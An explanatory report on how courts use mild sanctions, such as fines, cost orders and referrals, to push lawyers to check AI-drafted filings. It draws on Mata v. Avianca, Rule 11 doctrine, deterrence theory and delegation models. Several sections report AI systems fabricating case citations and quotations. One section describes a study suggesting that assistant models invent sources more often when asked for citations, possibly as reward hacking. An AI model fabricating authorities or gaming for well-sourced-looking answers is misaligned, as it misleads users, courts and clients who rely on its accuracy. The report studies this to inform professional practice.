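# Soft procedural sanctions as incentives for careful AI use by professionals

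## Why are professionals penalised for unchecked AI output?

In June 2023, in *Mata v. Avianca*, a federal judge in New York ordered two lawyers and their firm to pay $5,000 for citing court decisions that ChatGPT had made up. It was the first high-profile case of its kind. In the now familiar pattern, a professional passes on an AI system's answer without checking it against the original source, and someone else finds the error. Courts and professional bodies usually respond with mild penalties, such as a warning, a modest fine, an order to pay some of the other side's legal costs (a cost order), a refusal to consider the argument, or a report to the professional's licensing body (a referral). These are soft procedural sanctions, meaning penalties that a court imposes within a proceeding, or that a professional body imposes, short of a ban on AI, damages or criminal punishment. It is an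 open question whether penalties this mild make people check AI output.

### Mata v. Avianca

Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca, alleging that a metal serving cart struck his knee on a flight from El Salvador to New York. Avianca asked the court to dismiss the claim because it was filed too late under the Montreal Convention, the treaty that governs such claims. Mata's lawyers wanted decisions holding that an airline's bankruptcy suspends the time limit. Steven Schwartz, who did the research, had always practised in state courts, and the firm's research subscription gave limited access to federal cases. So he tried ChatGPT, which he took for a kind of search engine. The judge's *Opinion and Order on Sanctions* (Castel, 2023) quotes his prompts, including "show me more cases", and each such request produced more invented cases. Peter LoDuca, a colleague of more than twenty-five years,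 signed the filing on 1 March 2023 because Schwartz was not admitted to that court. LoDuca read it for style and looked up none of the cases.

Accounts differ on how many of the cases were fake. According to the opinion, Avianca's lawyers listed seven decisions that they could not find, and the court then ordered Mata's lawyers to produce nine of the authorities they had cited. They handed over copies or excerpts of eight, and later admitted that ChatGPT had generated six of these (*Varghese*, *Miller*, *Petersen*, *Shaboon*, *Martinez* and *Durden*). The ninth was *Zicherman v. Korean Air Lines*. The US Supreme Court decided a case of that name in 1996, on a different point, but the reference in the filing belongs to an unrelated case from another court. Six is therefore the safe count of wholly fake opinions, and accounts that give seven probably include *Zicherman*.

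The lawyers' conduct after the filing mattered more than the filing itself. In its reply of 15 March, Avianca said plainly that it could not find the cases, and LoDuca forwarded the reply to Schwartz without reading it. When the court demanded copies, LoDuca asked for more time because he was on vacation, when in fact Schwartz was the one going away. On 25 April the firm filed ChatGPT's excerpts as if they came from real opinions. The judge called the legal analysis in *Varghese* "gibberish". The case begins as a claim over a death and turns into the complaint of a passenger whom an airline had kept off an overbooked flight. Schwartz had searched for that case and failed to find it, and did not tell the court. On 4 May Castel (2023), in *Order to Show Cause*, called the situation "an unprecedented circumstance" and told LoDuca to explain why the court should not punish him. The lawyers made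 their first admission three weeks later.

Because Judge Castel had raised the matter and Avianca had not, the law required a finding of bad faith, which is more than carelessness. He based that finding on what the two lawyers had avoided learning and what they had told the court. He wrote that if they had owned up in March or April, the record "now would look quite different". The governing rule limits a penalty to what is enough to deter the offender and others like them. Press coverage had already embarrassed the lawyers, their remorse seemed sincere, they had gained nothing and had clean disciplinary records, and the judge thought a repeat unlikely. Avianca had not asked for its legal fees, and the firm had already arranged training on AI. Castel set the penalty at $5,000 and ordered that the opinion be sent to Mata and to every judge whose name ChatGPT had put on a fake decision.

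### Hallucination and the kinds of citation error

A hallucination is content that an AI system invents and presents as fact. A language model without a search tool relies on what it learned in training, which usually includes much more about famous cases than obscure ones. It can still produce a correctly formatted reference to an obscure case, because legal references follow a rigid pattern of party names, volume, page and year. *Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) sorts the errors that courts have discussed into five kinds.

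| Kind of error | Example | What it takes to catch |
|---|---|---|
| The case does not exist | "Graham v. Nyquist (1974)", in a filing in Nevada | A database search |
| The name does not match the reference | "Tinch v. Video Indus. Servs.", with a Westlaw number that belongs to *Dolberry v. Jakob* | A database search |
| The page is wrong | The right case, cited to page 511 for a passage on page 514 (a constructed example) | The opinion with its official page numbers |
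| The quotation is invented | Words in quotation marks that do not appear in *Chambers v. NASCO*, a real Supreme Court decision | The text of the opinion |
| The case does not say what the filing claims | *Blackwell v. Eskin*, cited on what a defamation plaintiff must show, a point it does not address | Reading and understanding the opinion |

A "fabricated citation" is a case, quotation or document that does not exist, and a "misrepresented authority" is a real source that someone misdescribes. One reference can contain several of these errors, and a brief often does. The fake *Varghese* opinion cited several real decisions by their correct names and numbers, but those decisions have nothing to do with bankruptcy and time limits.

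Citing a real authority for a proposition it does not support is easy to underrate as an error, because a quick search finds the authority and seems to confirm the citation. The error is also common. Charlotin, a scholar who keeps a public database of court matters involving AI hallucinations, labels fabricated, falsely quoted and misrepresented material separately. By October 2026 the database held 2,203 matters, and *Commit or Abstain?* (Demir, 2026) reports that 933 of them involved this error.

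### How often AI tools err

The best-known figures on hallucination in legal research tools come from *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2025), which put more than 200 legal questions to tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters. These tools search a legal database and then have a language model write an answer from the results. Their makers had advertised them as largely free of hallucinations, but they hallucinated on 17% to 33% of the questions. Earlier work had found rates of 58% to 82% for general chatbots on legal questions. The study counted any answer that contained a false statement or wrongly claimed a source's support as a hallucination. LLRX's *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* points out that the test predates both companies' newer assistants, CoCounsel and Protégé, so the figures do not measure what lawyers buy today.

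Newer versions of ChatGPT still fabricate case citations, though less often than the GPT-3.5 models did. Liu and colleagues gave the same 92 drafting requests to eight successive versions, each the default for free users when it was current, and checked more than 8,000 case citations. About 25% of the citations from the GPT-3.5 models were fabricated. The rate fell to 1.23% with a mid-2024 release of GPT-4o, then rose to 6.57% with GPT-5.1 in late 2025. These figures count only the first two kinds of error in the table, so the full error rate is at least this high.

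Tests from late 2026 suggest that the strongest models now rarely invent law, at least where the law is statutory. *NitiBench+* (2026) tested 33 models on Thai law from memory. All 13 proprietary models cited non-existent sections at or near 0% of the time, while some small open models did so in around a fifth of their citations. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), only 1.6% of 5,140 citations from 15 models pointed to a non-existent provision, but 45.2% pointed to a real provision that did not support the answer. GPT-5.4 got 90.3% of its citations right, compared with 23.1% for the weakest model.

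American case law, which is larger and less orderly than a code, seems to be harder for models. In *LegalCiteBench*, Chen and Yin (2026) asked 21 models to supply US authorities from memory, and even the best scored below 7 out of 100 on retrieving and completing citations. On the tasks that relied most on recall, 20 of the 21 gave a concrete but misleading answer more than 94% of the time. Demir tested a related weakness by giving models a passage from a court opinion and a list of possible holdings that left out the correct one, with "None of these" as an available answer. Six current chatbot-style models still picked a wrong holding in 38% to 86% of such cases. They were mostly cheap, fast models on low reasoning settings, and stronger ones may well do better.

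In Vals AI's *VLAIR*, a blind comparison on 200 US legal research questions, four AI products scored 78% to 81% for accuracy in mid-2025 and beat a group of lawyers working without AI on every criterion. These results make it hard to justify checking on the ground that AI is worse than an unaided lawyer, but the products still lost about a fifth of the marks for accuracy, and a made-up case looks just like a real one. The problem also occurs outside law. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) found that ten models fabricated between 11.4% and 56.8% of their academic references.

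Professionals who ask an AI model for citations may make it more likely to fabricate them. In a preregistered study, *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, Naboulsi (2026) put 900 questions on US case law, science and medicine to twelve openly available models. Some were raw text predictors, and others had been further trained as assistants. Among the assistants, asking for at least two citations raised the share of answers containing a fabricated one from 34% to 74%. The scoring method as first registered, before a correction for false matches, gives a smaller rise, from 32% to 57%. Requests for equally long answers that did not mention sources produced fabrications in only 45% of answers, so length alone does not explain the rise. The raw predictors did not show the same rise, apart from one that Naboulsi added later.

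Naboulsi suspects that training rewards answers that look well sourced, but calls this "possibly, but not proven" because the study never changed the reward. The study also tested no closed models, so it cannot show how the leading commercial systems behave. Still, the result is worrying for lawyers, who need authorities and will naturally ask for them, as Schwartz did with "show me more cases".

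### Who bears the cost

A professional who skips the check saves time but leaves other people to do the work. In *Mata*, Avianca's lawyers and then the court had to search for decisions that did not exist, and the clerk of another federal court had to confirm that *Varghese* was not one of its rulings. Liu and colleagues describe this as verification work moving from the filer to the opponent, law clerks and judges, and they quote a judge who called it an "enormous waste of judicial resources". Each document is also taking longer to check, because newer ChatGPT versions put more citations into each draft and choose less famous cases. Lawyers who have filed fabricated citations often say they had no time to verify them, which in effect admits that they left that work to others.

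Unchecked AI output can harm a client's case, since a brief built on invented cases may leave out real ones that would have helped. In *United States v. Farris*, a criminal appeal decided in April 2026, the court became suspicious because the main brief's file name was "CoCounsel Skill Results", as The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a legal blog, reports. The court found three problematic citations. According to the State Bar of Michigan's *e-Journal Summary* (2026), it removed the defendant's appointed lawyer in the middle of the appeal and refused to pay for the work.

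Fake cases can also enter the legal record. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) reports that Westlaw and Lexis, the two main American case-law databases, imported the full text of *Varghese* from the appendix to the sanctions opinion, with links to other fake cases. They removed it within days. Even the lawyers whom the Mata firm hired for its defence listed three of the fake cases as authorities in their own brief before catching the mistake.

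### The duty of whoever signs

Professionals are penalised because whoever signs a document is responsible for its contents, a duty much older than AI. In American federal courts, signing a filing certifies under Rule 11 that the signer has made a reasonable inquiry into the law. LoDuca's trust in a long-standing colleague did not excuse him. Castel held that a poor inquiry might have been merely unreasonable, but that signing after no inquiry at all was bad faith. The firm was liable along with its lawyers. Rule 11 also binds self-represented litigants (parties who appear without a lawyer), though they have no professional licence to lose.

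Using AI does not in itself breach this duty. The court in *Mata* opened its opinion by stating that there is "nothing inherently improper" in using a reliable AI tool. The New York State Bar Association's *Avoiding Sanctions in the Gen AI Era* similarly describes AI as a helpful aid that cannot take over a lawyer's own duties of competence, supervision and candour. Using a tool from a reputable company does not shift the responsibility either. CoCounsel, the tool in *Farris*, belongs to Westlaw, and Demir cites a second federal case, from October 2026, in which the writer of several filings admitted taking some of the legal points in them from Westlaw's AI without checking them.

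Criminal law barely covers this conduct. The judge in *Mata* concluded that the federal crime of forging a judge's signature did not apply, because the fake opinions carried no signature or seal. Bans and liability are more plausible alternatives to soft sanctions. A ban forbids professionals from using AI for some or all of their work, however accurate the output. Liability makes a professional pay damages to a client or another person who can prove that the error caused a loss.

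## How could a modest penalty change the decision to check?

A lawyer with an AI-drafted brief can verify it, meaning check each citation against the original source, or file it as it stands. If the lawyer simply compares costs, skipping the check pays when

C > p × q × L

A penalty changes the decision to check only if it lifts the lawyer's expected loss from not checking, p × q × L, above the cost of checking, C. Here p is the chance that the document contains an error, and q, the detection rate, is the share of unchecked errors that someone notices and raises. L is what the lawyer loses when that happens, including any penalty.

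### A worked example

Suppose a brief has 20 citations, each takes five minutes to check, and the lawyer's time is worth $300 an hour, so C is $500. If each citation independently has a 1% chance of being wrong, the chance that at least one is wrong is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%. Checking is worthwhile if the loss exceeds C / (p × q).

| Cost of checking (C) | Detection rate (q) | Loss above which checking pays (L) |
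|---|---|---|
| $500 | 30% | about $9,150 |
| $500 | 90% | about $3,050 |
| $50, with checking software | 30% | about $915 |

At a 30% detection rate, a lawyer who never checks such briefs files about 18 of them for each one that leads to trouble. Skipping those checks saves about $9,150 of time, so the habit remains profitable if the resulting loss is smaller than that. Fines alone are often smaller. *Harboring No Hallucinations* (Rodriguez, 2026) puts the fines federal judges have imposed on individual lawyers in these cases at $250 to $7,500.

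The threshold depends heavily on the error rate. At the 6.57% that Liu and colleagues measured for GPT-5.1, p is about 74%, and a loss of about $2,240 is enough to make checking worthwhile at a 30% detection rate. If a better tool got only one citation in a thousand wrong, the loss would have to exceed $84,000. Better tools make a given penalty a weaker incentive to check. They also make checking less valuable, and at some point an unchecked brief becomes a reasonable risk for everyone.

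The example simplifies in two ways. First, errors tend to cluster, since one bad session with a chatbot can produce six fake cases, as it did in *Mata*. For the same average error rate, clustering leaves fewer briefs with an error, which raises the threshold, although a brief with six fakes is easier to catch. Second, the example treats all checks alike. Confirming that a case exists might take a minute, while finding out whether it supports the argument means reading it. An opponent is also more likely to notice a case that does not exist than one that the brief misrepresents. So a modest penalty may be enough to make lawyers look up cases but too small to make them read the cases.

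The inequality includes only the lawyer's own costs, but a check also benefits other people. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) makes the general point that a business deploying AI pays the full cost of its own checking but gets only a fraction of the benefit. If each extra unit of checking costs more than the last, businesses check less than would be best for society. In litigation, much of the benefit goes to the opponent and the court.

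Hila (2026), in *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma*, describes a similar conflict among AI users as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by cheating whatever the other does, yet both would be better off if neither cheated. Suppose a lawyer earns T by skipping the check while a rival checks, R if both check, P if neither does, and S by checking alone, with T > R > P > S. If an expected penalty for skipping is subtracted from T and P, checking becomes the better choice whatever the rival does once the penalty exceeds both T − R and P − S. The second gap is what a lawyer loses by checking when everyone else skips the check and works faster. Hila argues that institutions can shift the payoffs through rewards and punishments, but the argument is theoretical and doesn't estimate how large they would have to be.

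### What else weighs on the decision

L includes more than the fine. A lawyer sanctioned in a public order can also lose clients, a job, or the trust of a judge whom the lawyer will meet again. If the lawyer values those losses at $8,000, a fine of a little over $1,150 is enough in the first row of the table. The best argument that a modest penalty can work is that the order imposing the fine also triggers these other losses, so the fine only has to make up the difference. A self-represented litigant who will never be in court again has much less to lose.

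Employers can discourage checking. A junior lawyer whose firm will not charge clients for checking has to do it in the evenings, and may fear a missed deadline more than a fine. A penalty on the junior alone does not punish the person who set the deadline, which is one reason to make the firm liable as well, as the judge did in *Mata*.

People's beliefs about p and q matter more than the true values. An overconfident lawyer who has used a tool fifty times without trouble may put p far too low. Steven Schwartz, the lawyer who used ChatGPT in *Mata*, did not know that it could invent a case. In his mind p was close to zero, so the penalty he expected was also close to zero, however large the sanction. A lawyer can make the same mistake without using an AI tool. In *United States v. Cohen* (2024), a different lawyer named Schwartz filed three fake cases that his client had sent him. As Rodriguez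 recounts, he assumed that another lawyer, whose skill he respected, had found them. Liu and colleagues note that self-represented litigants are often unaware that AI fabricates cases, and that they lack the commercial databases that make checking quick.

A penalty cannot influence a choice that a person does not know they have. It can teach that person afterwards, and press coverage can teach others, but the effect then comes from the information, which a warning without a penalty might convey just as well. Lack of time can also prevent checking. A lawyer with an hour left before a deadline may be unable to check 20 citations however large the penalty, but the prospect of one could still persuade that lawyer to start earlier next time, cite fewer cases or ask for an extension.

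### Certainty, severity and speed

Deterrence theory, which grew out of the study of crime, distinguishes the certainty of a punishment (how likely it is), its severity (how much it hurts) and its speed (how soon it follows the offence). In the inequality, doubling the certainty q has the same effect as doubling the severity L, but research on crime suggests that people respond more to certainty. Nagin's review of that research, *Deterrence*, concludes that the certainty of being caught deters more than the severity of the punishment, and Tyler (2024) ranks likelihood first, speed second and severity last.

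Part of Nagin's explanation is that getting caught brings censure and loss of standing whatever the sentence, and these informal consequences may be far worse than the formal ones. Nagin also finds that severity has diminishing returns. Longer sentences for gun crimes in Richmond, Virginia, had no apparent effect. California's "three strikes" law cut arrests by about 20% among people who already had two strikes, but the added prison years probably far outweighed that benefit. If professionals respond in the same way, going from no penalty to a modest one should matter more than going from a modest penalty to a heavy one. The modest penalty must still be enough to deter, since in Nagin's words the consequences "need not be draconian, just sufficiently costly".

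This evidence comes mostly from street crime and prison, so applying it to lawyers is an analogy. Lawyers have more professional standing to lose, which makes the informal consequences greater. Many also never decided to break a rule, and deterrence theory explains little about the behavior of people who did not know they were taking a risk.

Nagin regards the effect of swift punishment as unclear even in theory, because people gain by postponing a fine but may want to get other punishments over with. A quick court response to unchecked AI output has a simpler benefit, because the same person files fewer unchecked documents before the court acts.

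Nagin stresses that the certainty of a penalty depends on several steps. For a fabricated citation to be punished, someone has to notice it and raise it, and the court then has to act. Courts differ on the last step. The judge in *Cohen* imposed no sanction because he found extreme carelessness but not bad faith, which the law also required in *Mata*. Rodriguez wants to drop the bad-faith requirement, which would make penalties more certain. He also wants to remove the 21-day period in which a lawyer can withdraw a filing before the other side asks for sanctions. This change would apply only to fake law and would make penalties faster.

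Scholars disagree about whether the expected loss is already high enough. *Generative Models Erode Human Temporal Learning Through Market Selection* (2026) cites law as a field where penalties have kept people checking, because lawyers now lose more by failing to check than by checking. It points to the *Mata* sanctions and to court orders that make lawyers certify their use of AI, but these show only that penalties exist, not that lawyers check. Rodriguez concludes the opposite, based on the growing number of cases and on judges' remarks, including one from a federal court in Indiana in 2025 that earlier penalties "have evidently failed to act as a deterrent".

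### Starting mild and escalating

Graduated sanctions start mild and get harsher when a violation is more serious, dishonest or repeated. Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite made the best-known case for them in *Responsive Regulation* (1992), a book about how governments should enforce rules against businesses. They picture the regulator's options as a pyramid with persuasion at its wide base. *Consequences of Tit‐for‐Tat Enforcement* describes the layers above persuasion as a ladder of sanctions, with coercion as the last resort. In *responsive regulation*, Braithwaite explains that the lower steps are cheaper and less coercive, and that a regulator should favour them by default until they fail. The lower steps work partly because everyone can see that the regulator can escalate to "the tough stuff".

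The pyramid also helps because a judge often cannot tell an ignorant lawyer from a calculating one when a fabricated citation first comes to light. A warning is enough for the ignorant lawyer. If the calculating one does it again, the judge knows more about that lawyer and can respond more harshly. Valerie Braithwaite (2007), in *Responsive Regulation and Taxation*, adds that the regulator should explain its disapproval, fill gaps in people's knowledge, escalate when it sees no genuine effort to comply, and step back down once cooperation begins. A mild first step also makes it easier to own up, which the lawyers in *Mata* did too late.

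The political scientist Elinor Ostrom found graduated sanctions in communities that had managed shared resources, such as irrigation water, for generations without ruining them. *Design principles derived from studies of long-enduring institutions* lists features these communities share. People who break the rules tend to receive sanctions that depend on the seriousness and context of the offence, imposed by other users or by officials who answer to them. Users, or people accountable to them, also monitor compliance. Where farmers take water in turns, for example, the next farmer in line has good reason to notice when someone takes water for too long.

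On this view, a small, visible penalty both discourages cheating and reassures people that someone is watching. People will follow a burdensome rule if they believe that most others follow it too, so this reassurance is one way out of the prisoner's dilemma. In litigation, the opposing lawyer is the equivalent of Ostrom's next farmer, because that lawyer gains by exposing a fake case. The comparison is weaker for an unopposed motion or a private memo to a client, where nobody has a strong reason to look. Ostrom's farmers also dealt with the same neighbours year after year, but a lawyer may appear before a different judge next month. Unless someone keeps a record, that judge will treat a second offence as a first.

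One objection is that a mild first penalty makes it profitable to skip checks until the first fine. Suppose the first penalty is a $1,000 fine and the second would end a career. In the first row of the table, a calculating lawyer skips every check until someone catches an error, saving about $9,150 on average by that point. The lawyer pays the $1,000 and checks everything from then on, so the career-ending penalty never applies. The threat of it does not deter the first offence either, because a lawyer who starts checking after the first fine pays no more for each check than one who has checked from the beginning.

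This argument is sound as far as it goes, but it assumes that the fine is the only consequence of a first offence. If future clients can find the order, the lawyer stands to lose more than $1,000. The argument also assumes that the lawyer will check reliably after the first fine. Someone who expects to slip again has good reason to avoid a first fine that would make the next penalty larger. Most importantly, the argument doesn't apply to people who didn't know they were taking a risk. The objection is therefore strongest for lawyers who know what AI tools do, and their share has presumably grown since *Mata*. A mild penalty makes more sense for lawyers who didn't know the risk than for every first offender.

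Regulators have also found gradual escalation hard to carry out, as Mascini (2013) notes in *Why was the enforcement pyramid so influential*. Courts are probably worse placed to do it than a regulator that deals with the same firms every year.

### A model of delegation and checking

Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, work out the choice in more detail. In their model a worker decides how likely they are to hand a task to AI (d) and, if they do, how much effort to spend on checking the result (s), with both running from 0 to 1. A worker who catches an error redoes the task by hand. The other variables, in simplified notation, are these:

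| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| A, W | The chance that the AI, or the worker alone, gets the task right |
| φ(s) | The chance that checking with effort s catches an AI error |
| b, ℓ | The worker's benefit from success and loss from failure |
| H | The cost to the worker of doing the task by hand |
| V(s) | The cost to the worker of checking with effort s |

The worker's net gain from checking is

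(1 − A) × φ(s) × [(b + ℓ) × W − H] − V(s)

The AI errs with probability 1 − A, and checking with effort s catches the error with probability φ(s). The worker then redoes the task at cost H and succeeds with probability W. Success brings the benefit b and avoids the loss ℓ, so it is worth b + ℓ. More effort catches more errors, but each extra unit catches fewer than the last and costs at least as much. Since b and ℓ enter only as a sum, a bonus for success and an equal penalty for failure have the same effect on checking. The model leaves out whether anyone notices a failure. If many failures go unnoticed, a penalty raises ℓ only by its size times the share of failures that are noticed.

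Workers do the task by hand, delegate it without checking, or delegate it and check. Their best choice is always to delegate fully or not at all, so a small difference in skill can abruptly switch a worker from one pattern to another. Huang and colleagues argue that workers check too little because their stakes differ from the institution's. The institution, which could be a law firm, gains more from success and loses more from failure than the worker does, and it bears only part of the burden of the worker's effort.

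In the paper's illustrative example, the AI succeeds 65% of the time and the worker 75%. Success instead of failure is worth 14 units to the worker (8 + 6) and 26 to the institution. For a worker of middling speed and fairly weak checking skill (0.5 and 0.3 on the paper's scales), the best choice under the paper's formulas is a checking effort of 0.49, which catches about 23% of the AI's errors. The institution would want the maximum effort of 1, which catches 37.5%, but the worker has too little at stake to check that much. At the effort the worker chooses, the institution does worse than it did before AI. At full effort it would do better, and the worker would still be better off than when working by hand.

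A penalty can close the gap. Raising this worker's loss per failure from 6 units to 11 increases effort to 0.95 and leaves the institution better off than it was without AI. A worker with much weaker checking skill (0.1) does not check at all until the loss passes about 14, and goes back to doing the task by hand once it passes about 17, so a heavy penalty works much like a ban for that worker.

Huang and colleagues also find that under a tight time limit, some people who would have worked by hand delegate without checking, because they don't have time to do anything else. When workers overestimate the AI's success rate as 70% when it is 65%, more of them delegate in ways that harm the institution. Raising the AI's true success rate can also do harm, because people who are good at the work but poor at checking may stop doing it by hand.

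The model is theoretical and does not estimate the size of these effects in practice. It covers one worker and one task, and leaves out learning and the loss of skill over time. The paper uses a set of chest X-ray readings to show how real data could be used in the model. One clinician got 44.7% of 38 cases fully right alone and 39.5% with AI help, spending about a third less time per case with the AI. That fits the pattern of a worker saving effort to the institution's detriment, but the difference in accuracy is two cases.

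An institution that can see the checking could pay for it directly. When Huang and colleagues add a small reward in proportion to checking effort, more workers check, and fewer make the institution worse off than it was before AI. For the middling worker above, the reward raises effort from 0.49 to 0.75. The institution is still slightly worse off than without AI, but its shortfall shrinks by more than half, even after it pays the reward. A reward has the advantage of being certain, because the worker collects it every time, whereas a penalty requires an error that someone notices. In the first row of the earlier table, a sure $100 for each checked brief has the same effect as adding about $1,830 to the loss. A firm could offer something similar by counting checking as paid work.

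In *Rewards and Regulation*, John Braithwaite (2002) argues that firms game regulatory rewards and that punishment is a more useful tool for regulators. Rewarding lawyers for signing a checklist clearly carries this risk, because they can fill it in without opening a single case.

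## How do US courts fine lawyers and shift costs for fabricated citations?

Federal trial judges have imposed most of their fines for fabricated citations under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, which govern civil cases in the federal trial courts. Under Rule 11, a lawyer who signs a filing certifies that they have made a reasonable inquiry into the law. A lawyer can sign without reading any of the cited cases, so the rule depends on judges to penalise lawyers who do this. The largest sums, however, are cost orders, and Rule 11 restricts when a judge can make one.

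### Rule 11 step by step

Rule 11, reproduced in Counsel Stack's *Fed. R. Civ. P. 11*, requires a lawyer, or a party without one, to sign every pleading and written motion. Anyone who signs, files or later argues from such a paper certifies that, to the best of their belief after "an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances", its legal arguments rest on existing law or on a non-frivolous case for changing it. The judge in *Mata* held that a fake opinion is not existing law. Because the rule also covers later argument, a lawyer who innocently files a fabricated citation and keeps relying on it after a warning breaks the rule again.

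Rule 11 doesn't say how much inquiry is reasonable, so judges have had to decide. In *Park v. Kim* (2024), which Rodriguez discusses, the federal appeals court for New York held that lawyers must "read, and thereby confirm the existence and validity of" the authorities they rely on. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Oklahoma (2026) tells filers that a reasonable inquiry requires a human to verify the cited authority, and that automated output alone is not enough. Under either standard, a lawyer who cites a real case without reading it has also broken the rule.

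An opponent who spots a violation must send the offender a draft motion for sanctions and wait 21 days, a period called the safe harbor, before filing it. If the offender withdraws or corrects the paper in that time, the opponent cannot file the motion or use Rule 11 to recover the cost of finding the fabricated citations. If the offender does nothing, the judge can impose a fine, payable to the court. The judge can also make the offender pay the opponent's reasonable legal fees, where that is needed for effective deterrence.

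A judge can instead start the process by issuing an order to show cause, which requires the lawyer to explain why the court should not impose a sanction. The U.S. District Court for the District of Arizona issued one in *Mavy v. Commissioner* after finding that a brief cited cases that did not exist, did not support the argument or did not contain the quoted words. There is no safe harbor once the judge has issued the order. Rodriguez finds that judges have started most of the proceedings over fabricated citations. When they do, Rule 11 does not allow them to award legal fees, so any fine goes to the court rather than the opponent.

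Whoever starts the process, the penalty may not exceed what "suffices to deter repetition of the conduct or comparable conduct by others". A judge may also strike the paper, reprimand the lawyer, order training or make a referral, or may impose no sanction. In *Strike 3 Holdings v. Doe* (2025), a California judge found three non-existent citations and only warned the lawyer. The rule also bars judges from fining clients for their lawyers' unsupported legal arguments.

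The limit is hard to apply because no judge knows how often the lawyer in court makes errors or how often those errors are caught. Rodriguez thinks it is difficult, "if not impossible", to tell an effective deterrent from an inconsequential one. In practice, judges look at what other judges have ordered, which helps explain why fines have stayed low.

### Powers outside Rule 11

Federal judges have two other important powers over lawyers' conduct. The first is inherent power, which courts have without any rule or statute so that they can manage their own cases. The second comes from a statute, 28 U.S.C. § 1927. If a lawyer "multiplies the proceedings in any case unreasonably and vexatiously", the judge can make that lawyer personally pay the resulting extra costs and fees.

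| Power | State of mind required | Who receives the money |
|---|---|---|
| Rule 11, on an opponent's motion | None, if a reasonable lawyer would not have filed the paper | The court, and the opponent if deterrence calls for it |
| Rule 11, on the judge's own initiative | Depends on the region | The court |
| Inherent power | Bad faith | The opponent, for costs that the misconduct caused |
| 28 U.S.C. § 1927 | Unreasonable and vexatious conduct | The opponent, for the extra costs |

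A judge can combine several sanctioning powers, as the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida did in *ByoPlanet International, LLC v. Johansson* (2025). James Paul, a Florida lawyer, had filed material invented by ChatGPT in eight related cases, four of them in that court. He had left the drafting to a paralegal, checked none of the citations, and carried on after an opponent pointed out the problem. The judge relied on Rule 11, the court's inherent power, § 1927 and the local rules. Rule 11 alone would not have supported a fee award, because the judge had started the sanctions process himself. He dismissed the four cases and made Paul pay the defendants' fees for all time spent answering filings that contained invented material. For two years, Paul must also attach the order to any new complaint he files in that court.

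### Is carelessness enough?

The rule-makers who revised Rule 11 in 1993 wrote in a note that judges would ordinarily issue show-cause orders only in situations "akin to a contempt of court". Contempt means defiance of a court's authority. Federal appeals courts disagree about what the note requires. According to Rodriguez, most of them, including the First, Third, Fifth, Sixth and Tenth Circuits, ask only whether a reasonable lawyer would have filed the paper. The Fourth, Ninth and Eleventh Circuits require conduct "akin to contempt". The Second Circuit, which covers New York, requires subjective bad faith, meaning the judge must find that the lawyer was personally dishonest.

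The Second Circuit adopted its test in *In re Pennie & Edmonds* (2003), a case about a client's false affidavit. It reasoned that a lawyer who faces a show-cause order has had no chance to withdraw the paper. If judges could penalize honest misjudgments then, lawyers might hold back legitimate arguments. Judge Underhill dissented because the text of Rule 11 contains no such test. He read the 1993 note as "predictive, not restrictive", a forecast of when judges would use the power.

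In *United States v. Cohen*, the judge found only carelessness and felt "compelled to conclude" that he could not sanction the lawyer for fabricated citations under the Second Circuit's test. In *Mata*, a judge in the same court imposed a penalty because he found bad faith. An opponent can still seek sanctions against a careless New York lawyer without showing bad faith, but the lawyer then has 21 days to withdraw the paper. A lawyer who is honest and reacts quickly can therefore avoid a Rule 11 penalty whether the judge or the opponent initiates the process, however little the lawyer checked the brief. Publicity and a possible referral are then the main deterrents.

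Outside New York, the official test predicts results poorly. In *Iovino v. Michael Stapleton Associates* (2024), a Virginia judge in the Fourth Circuit followed *Cohen* and imposed no sanctions. California judges, in the Ninth Circuit, have been stricter under nominally the same standard. One held that a lawyer's intentions were irrelevant, as the law firm Duane Morris reports in *AI Hallucinated Case Citations Prompt Sanctions And Delay Class Action Settlement* (2026). In *Flowz Digital v. Dalal* (2025), another California judge fined a lawyer who had relied on Lexis+ AI, a research tool from a leading legal publisher, and held that good faith was "no excuse".

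The judge in *ByoPlanet* noted that the Eleventh Circuit has never settled whether the "akin to contempt" standard requires bad faith. He found bad faith anyway, which makes the sanction easier to defend on appeal. Other judges have the same reason to look for bad faith even where carelessness might be enough.

### Fines and cost orders

Judges set fines at the amount they think will deter misconduct. A cost order reimburses the opponent, so its size depends mainly on the opposing lawyers' hours and rates. Fines are the most common sanction under Rule 11. The amount often reflects the lawyer's role, within Rodriguez's range of $250 to $7,500. In *Wadsworth v. Walmart* (2025), the lawyer who drafted a motion with eight fake cases paid $3,000, and two others who had signed it paid $1,000 each.

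Cost orders are less common and often much larger. Rodriguez lists these among others, all from 2025:

| Case | What the lawyer filed | Cost order |
|---|---|---|
| *Seither & Cherry v. Oakland Automation* (Michigan) | Several invented quotations or case summaries | $1,485 |
| *Jackson v. Auto-Owners* (Georgia) | Fake cases in answer to a motion to dismiss | $6,462 |
| *Mattox v. Product Innovations Research* (Oklahoma) | 28 false or misleading citations in 11 filings | $23,496 |
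| *Puerto Rico Soccer League v. Federación Puertorriqueña de Futbol* | At least 55 defective citations | $24,492 |
| *ByoPlanet v. Johansson* (Florida) | Invented cases and quotations in a group of related lawsuits | $85,568 |

Cost awards do not closely track the number of errors, because an opponent's legal bill depends on the lawsuit as well as on the fake citations. A lawyer cannot know the amount in advance. This uncertain but potentially very large bill may worry a cautious lawyer more than a known fine of the same average size, though it may have little effect on an overconfident one.

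Judges also disagree about which hours count. In *Fang v. Hechalou* (U.S. District Court for the Central District of California, 2025), the opponent's lawyer claimed $4,837 for about ten hours spent only on answering the false citations. The judge in *ByoPlanet* doubted that the defendants deserved everything they asked for, since they would have spent some of the time anyway. He added that a paralegal or junior lawyer could have done some of the partner's research.

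The Oregon Court of Appeals, a state court, took a broader view in *Williams v. Honl*. Chief Judge Lagesen (2026) awarded the opponent $8,044.25 for about 23 hours of work, most of it spent writing its entire answering brief. In the brief it was answering, six of the nine cited cases came with invented quotations or points of law that they could not plausibly support. The court struck that brief and allowed a new one, so the opponent's first answer was wasted and it would have to write a second. Lagesen did not add a fine because she considered the award significant in itself and trusted the lawyer not to do it again.

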